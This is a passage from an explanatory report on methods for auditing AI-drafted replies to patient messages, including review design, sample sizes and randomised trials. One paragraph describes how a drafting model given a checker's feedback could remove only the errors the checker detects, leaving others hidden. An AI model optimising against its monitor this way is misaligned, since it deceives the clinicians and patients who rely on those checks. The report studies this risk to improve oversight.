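| Checker gives 0.41 more false alarms per draft | 0.68 | 1.10 | 0.62 |

The first change is good for patients and the second is bad, while the third doesn't affect them directly. Reporting both rates only partly separates these cases, because a checker that stopped detecting most obvious errors would produce the same numbers as a drafting model that stopped making them.

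The hospital can test whether the checker has changed by rerunning it on a fixed set of old drafts. If the results are the same, the hospital can then look at the average for all new drafts, used or not. Clinicians' choices can't affect that average, so a change in it points to the drafting model, its prompts or the mix of messages. If the average is also stable, clinicians are probably choosing differently.

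With small samples, a hospital could detect only the largest changes. If it checked as many drafts in each period as Stanford did, the ratio would have to rise from 0.40 to about 0.83, closing most of the gap, before the change clearly exceeded chance. This calculation allows for clustering by assuming 3.3 errors in every flagged draft.

Direct audits avoid some of these problems. *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial* is a plan for testing a chatbot that helps patients prepare for a colonoscopy. Under the plan, clinicians review a random 10% of sessions each week, rising to 25% if errors exceed set limits. One piece of advice that could directly cause physical harm is enough to suspend the part of the chatbot that gave it. These rules depend on how serious the errors are, not on which answers people choose to use.

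The ratio no longer tests the checker once clinicians can see its flags. If they discard drafts because the checker flagged them, even random flags will be more common among discarded drafts, and the checker will pass. In the later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues say they eventually want the checker to work in the live system and send feedback directly to the drafting model. The model could then remove only the errors the checker detects, so the checker would find few errors in either group, however many remained. Feedback from a checker that lacks relevant information could also make drafts worse. When Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that wasn't given the material the answers had to be consistent with, the revised answers were worse than the originals on two kinds of task.

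## How should used and discarded drafts be compared?

A hospital planning its own comparison should first decide which of three questions it wants to answer, because each needs different data.

| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Are used drafts better than discarded ones? | Errors in used and discarded drafts, as the model wrote them |
| Do clinicians detect errors? | How often clinicians use faulty drafts and sound drafts for similar messages |
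| Are the messages patients receive safe? | Errors in replies sent with and without a draft available |

The Stanford comparison by Chen and colleagues answers only the first question, and the answers to different questions can conflict. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarises a retrospective study in which adopting a drafting tool was associated with slower turnaround, but AI-drafted responses were associated with faster replies. One possible reason is that clinicians used drafts for messages they could answer quickly anyway.

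### Sorting the drafts

The hospital should define what counts as using a draft before anyone counts errors, so that nobody can choose the definition that gives the largest gap between used and discarded drafts. Clinicians often have more than two ways to reply. In New York, they could start with the draft, start from scratch or open their usual reply window, according to NYU Tandon. Someone who went straight to the usual window may never have looked at the draft.

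Five groups would cover most cases:

- **Kept:** the clinician started with the draft, and at least half of its words are in the sent reply.
- **Heavily edited:** the clinician started with the draft, but less than half of it remains.
- **Passed over:** the draft was on the screen long enough to read, and the clinician wrote a different reply.
- **Unread:** the draft arrived too late, or the clinician began a reply too quickly to have read it.
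- **Unanswered:** nobody sent a written reply.

The hospital would mainly compare the first two groups, combined, with the drafts clinicians passed over. Leaving out heavily edited drafts would exclude many whose errors clinicians had corrected, making used drafts look better than they were. The hospital should still report heavily edited drafts separately, because clinicians deleted some of them entirely.

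The 50% cutoff is arbitrary, but software can apply it consistently, whereas clinicians differ on what counts as a heavy edit. Of the general-message drafts that Lee and colleagues' two reviewers would use, one reviewer thought 26% needed major edits and the other thought 65% did.

Timestamps can identify many unread drafts. Tai-Seale and colleagues report that drafts in San Diego took an average of 55 seconds to arrive on one day in January 2024, and that physicians saw the message without a draft if none arrived within four minutes. A clinician who starts a blank reply five seconds after opening a message can't have read a 60-word draft. But one who waits a minute may have spent it on the chart, so some unread drafts will remain among the discarded ones.

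Unread drafts are a useful comparison group because nobody has judged them. If drafts that clinicians read and discarded had no more errors than unread drafts for the same type of message, errors were probably not why clinicians discarded them.

### Choosing which drafts to review

At Stanford's adoption rate of 8.4%, a random sample of 600 drafts would include only about 50 used ones. Reviewers would learn more from 300 used and 300 discarded drafts. Drawing both groups from the same message types would also make it easier to adjust for those types.

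Sampling used drafts more heavily doesn't bias the comparison between the groups, but it does bias the overall error rate. Suppose 15% of the used drafts and 30% of the discarded ones contain an error. The average across the 600 reviewed drafts is 22.5%. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.084 × 15% + 0.916 × 30%, or about 29%, which is the hospital's actual rate. (The error rates are invented.)

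### Judging the drafts

Two clinicians should independently judge each draft, with access to the patient's chart. The reviewers in Lee and colleagues' study had no charts, so they could not have noticed if a draft cited another patient's test result.

The reviewers should see the chart as it was when the model wrote the draft. Later entries could include the sent reply, which would reveal whether the clinician used the draft. They could also include an emergency visit, which would make a missing warning seem more obvious than it was. Blind review is practical, as Small and colleagues showed with AI and human replies.

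Even well-trained reviewers disagree about whether a record contains an error. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested AI error alerts at 15 clinics in Nairobi. They had 108 physicians rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing about the tool or the study's purpose. The physicians received video training and agreed examples of each score. For 1,387 of the visits, two physicians rated the record independently. Their agreement on whether it contained a meaningful error was low, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29 depending on the type of error.

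Disagreement on this scale would hide much of a real difference. If reviewers make mistakes independently and flag about the right number of drafts overall, a kappa of 0.25 implies that a true gap of 10 percentage points would look like a gap of about 5, and detecting it would take roughly four times as many drafts. These estimates are calculated from those assumptions. The hospital should therefore have the two reviewers discuss their disagreements and call in a third if they can't agree. A randomised trial of the same Kenyan tool used this procedure (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

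Reviewers should also score how much harm each error could do and how likely that harm is if the clinician sends the draft unchanged. The hospital's main result could then be the share of drafts with at least one potentially harmful error. Korom and colleagues similarly counted either of the two lowest scores on a five-point scale as a clinically meaningful error.

### Scoring the draft and the reply together

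Once the reviewers have recorded their judgement of the draft, they can look at the reply the clinician sent. For each error in a used draft, they note whether it remains in the reply, and also look for new errors.

Suppose the reviewers score 100 used drafts this way (the numbers are invented):

| | Error in the reply | No error in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the draft | 12 | 8 |
| No error in the draft | 3 | 77 |

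Clinicians removed the errors from eight drafts and added errors to three, so the share of messages with an error fell from 20% to 15%. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only these 11 messages. If removing and adding errors were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur about 23% of the time. The hospital would need more than 100 pairs to show that editing made the messages safer.

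The advantage of pairing is that both texts share the same patient, question and clinician. The Kenyan clinics used a similar method to audit an earlier version of their tool. For 100 visits, reviewers had the notes the clinician wrote before seeing the AI's advice, the advice itself and the final notes.

### How many drafts are enough?

The number of drafts depends on how common the error is and how large a difference the hospital wants to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

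drafts per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of drafts with the error in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%.

Distinguishing 1% from 0.5% requires about 4,700 drafts per group by the formula (7.84 × 0.014875 / 0.000025). The table shows this result and some easier cases, all assuming that drafts are independent.

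| Shares to distinguish | Drafts per group | Available drafts needed at 8.4% adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 | 4,600 |
| 20% and 10% | 196 | 2,300 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 28,000 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 56,000 |

A hospital can therefore compare overall error rates with a few hundred drafts from each group, but comparing the rate of a single rare error, such as a missed escalation, takes thousands from each. Higher adoption helps only until discarded drafts become the scarcer group. They would be scarcer at the Dutch hospital's 58% adoption rate, where about 11,200 available drafts would be enough for the rare-error comparison.

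Stanford's 132 used drafts are too few to measure rare errors reliably. If 1% of used drafts missed an escalation, there would still be a 27% chance that none of the 132 did. But the full archive of 146,681 messages should contain about 12,300 used drafts if the sample's adoption rate applies throughout.

Reviewers' time would be the main expense. If each review took three minutes, two reviewers would need 940 hours between them to read 9,400 drafts. The error checker could reduce those hours if physicians checked the errors it flagged and read a random sample of the unflagged drafts. The hospital could use that sample to correct for missed errors. Software costs would be small in comparison. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that four AI tasks, including drafting a reply, cost at most about $0.044 per message with GPT-4.1.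 At that price, processing Stanford's whole archive would cost about $6,500, although a prompt with 59 error codes and past exchanges would be longer and cost more.

### Allowing for differences between clinicians

One clinician's drafts aren't independent, because they tend to involve the same patients, prompts and habits. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect:

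design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average number of drafts per clinician, and ρ measures how similar one clinician's drafts are to each other, compared with drafts from all clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 visits per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. With the same design effect, comparing 1% with 0.5% would require about 7,000 drafts per group and 84,000 available drafts.

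Even a ρ this small matters if a few clinicians supply most of the used drafts. The design effect would be 3.8 with 500 drafts per clinician, but only 1.3 with 50. The hospital should therefore limit how many drafts it takes from any one clinician. The design effect may be smaller than the formula suggests when the same clinicians supply both used and discarded drafts, because some of the differences between clinicians cancel out.

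The analysis also has to treat clinicians as the units. A simple way is to draw clinicians at random with replacement, keep all of each one's drafts, recalculate the difference and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the difference is. Korom and colleagues used a regression that grouped visits by clinician and adjusted for the clinic and the patient. This reduced the tool's estimated effect on history-taking errors from 32% to 25% but barely changed the estimate for treatment errors.

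### Messages that reach strict or lenient clinicians by chance

Careful sampling and blind review can show whether used drafts are better than discarded ones, but not why. A shared inbox can help identify the cause if the next free nurse always takes the next message. Strict and lenient nurses then receive drafts of similar quality, so differences in their patients or questions can't explain differences in which drafts they use.

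In an invented example, strict nurses use 100 of every 1,000 drafts, and 10 of those contain an error. Lenient nurses use 500 of every 1,000, and 70 of those contain an error. The lenient nurses' 400 additional drafts include 60 with an error, so an estimated 15% of borderline drafts, the ones only lenient nurses use, contain an error.

The calculation assumes that nurses don't pick out the easy messages and that lenient nurses would use every draft a strict nurse would. The second assumption is doubtful, because physicians often disagree about which drafts are usable. Comparing the replies the two groups send also requires assuming that lenient and strict nurses are equally good at answering patients.

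This design uses existing records and doesn't change anyone's care, so it raises few ethical problems beyond privacy. Most of the work is reviewing the drafts. Many hospitals can't use it, though, because they send messages to the patient's own care team. They could assign routine messages within a team at random, but patients who expect a reply from a nurse they know might object.

### Showing drafts to some clinicians and not others

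Tai-Seale and colleagues' study in San Diego came close to the trial a hospital would need, but it measured time and reply length rather than errors. The researchers randomly assigned 25 physicians to get drafts immediately and 27 to get them after three weeks, and compared both groups with 70 colleagues who hadn't volunteered. They used a waiting list because, they argued, denying volunteers a possibly helpful tool might be unethical.

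With the same design, reviewers could compare errors in replies from physicians with and without access to AI drafts. This would show whether access makes replies safer overall, counting those written without using the draft, but not whether used drafts are better than discarded ones.

Low adoption makes such a trial very large. Suppose 10% of replies written without a draft contain an error, and starting from a draft raises this to 15%. If clinicians use 8.4% of drafts, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.4%, and the trial would need about 80,000 replies per group. At 50% adoption the rate would rise to 12.5%, and 2,500 per group would be enough. (These are calculations from invented error rates. They ignore clustering and assume that discarded drafts have no effect.)

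The trial can be more informative if the system writes every draft but hides some of them. Korom and colleagues' tool had a "shadow mode" that recorded the alerts clinicians without access would have seen. A hospital could do the same with drafts and look at cases where the draft lacks a necessary warning. In an invented example, if the warning were missing from 60 of 100 replies when clinicians could see the draft and from 45 of 100 when it was hidden, seeing the draft would have caused about 15 omissions per 100 replies. This comparison includes any influence from drafts that clinicians read and discarded.

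Software could show or hide each draft at random, so that each clinician's replies with and without drafts could be compared. But clinicians may learn from the drafts they see and change how they write without them, which would make the two conditions more alike. Agweyu and colleagues therefore assigned each clinician to one condition, but a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool.

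A trial also needs to run long enough for clinicians to get used to the tool. In Korom and colleagues' study, clinicians with alerts made about 4% fewer treatment errors than those without them in the first month and 13% fewer in the following seven weeks, after the clinics had improved the tool and begun coaching staff. A three-week trial could miss such a change.

Errors in the text are a more practical main outcome than harm to patients. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with a sizeable benefit or a slight harm. They report that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as hospitalisation and death, would take more than 100,000 patients.

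Ethical review depends on how the hospital introduces the drafts. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes a trial of AI-written visit notes at the University of Wisconsin in which clinicians received the tool in stages, in random order. The university had bought the software for clinical use anyway, so the trial qualified for expedited review as minimal risk. Clinicians consented to take part. The Kenyan trial required written consent from both clinicians and patients, and an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients.

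Reporting standards for such trials already exist. The Wisconsin protocol followed SPIRIT-AI, a guideline for planning AI trials. Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI, its counterpart for reporting results, and guidance for trials that randomise groups.

### Showing error flags at random

A hospital with an error checker could run it on every draft but show its flags to only half of the clinicians. If the clinicians who saw the flags used fewer faulty drafts or corrected more errors than the others, the flags would be the likely cause. Korom and colleagues' study used this design, but its alerts were about clinicians' own decisions during visits.

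People, not the checker, should judge the results, because clinicians who see the checker's flags will mainly fix what it detects. In Korom and colleagues' study, the group with alerts had 13% fewer treatment errors when physicians judged the results, 22% fewer when GPT-4.1 did, and 19% fewer when o3 did. The alert tool also ran on an OpenAI model, so the two models may have shared some of its standards, which could explain the difference.

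Accurate flags may have little effect if clinicians ignore them. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered the most serious alerts and rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 of these cases and ignored it in 232.

Hiding a flag about a possible emergency would be hard to justify. The hospital could show all such flags and randomise only the less serious ones, but it would then learn nothing about whether the most important flags work. Alternatively, another clinician could review hidden emergency flags immediately, but this costs more and requires someone to be available whenever messages arrive.

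### Planted errors and a free choice

Deciding at random which drafts contain errors is the most direct way to test whether clinicians detect them. A hospital can't do this with real patients, but it can in a simulation. Biro and colleagues' experiment with 20 physicians, which PCMED Project summarises, shows that planting errors in drafts is practical. A new version of the experiment should give every participant a button for starting a blank reply.

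Each message would need a sound draft and a faulty one that differ only in the planted error. One clinician might see Anna Reed's draft with advice on when to seek help, and another might see it without. If clinicians used the two versions equally often, they would not be screening out that error. Researchers could also check whether those who used the faulty version corrected it. Some participants could answer without a draft to show how often clinicians omit the advice on their own.

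If 60 clinicians each answered 20 messages, four of them with a faulty draft, they would make 240 decisions about faulty drafts and 960 about sound ones. This would give about 80% power to detect a difference between using 40% of faulty drafts and 50% of sound ones, before allowing for clustering. Including more faulty drafts would reduce the number of clinicians needed, but might make clinicians unusually suspicious.

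The main assumption is that clinicians behave as they would at work, although they know that researchers are watching and no patient is waiting. The risk to patients is negligible. The main demands are clinicians' time and the work of writing errors that are plausible but detectable.

A study with planted errors could use Gleason and colleagues' test system at Johns Hopkins. It runs separately from the live record system and contains 6,941 real requests for medical advice from 497 patients. Software removes names and other identifying details, but it misses some and occasionally hides the name of a drug, which would make a planted medication error impossible to judge. Clinicians and others who tried the system also asked for more information about each patient. Without it, participants couldn't catch errors that are apparent only from the chart.
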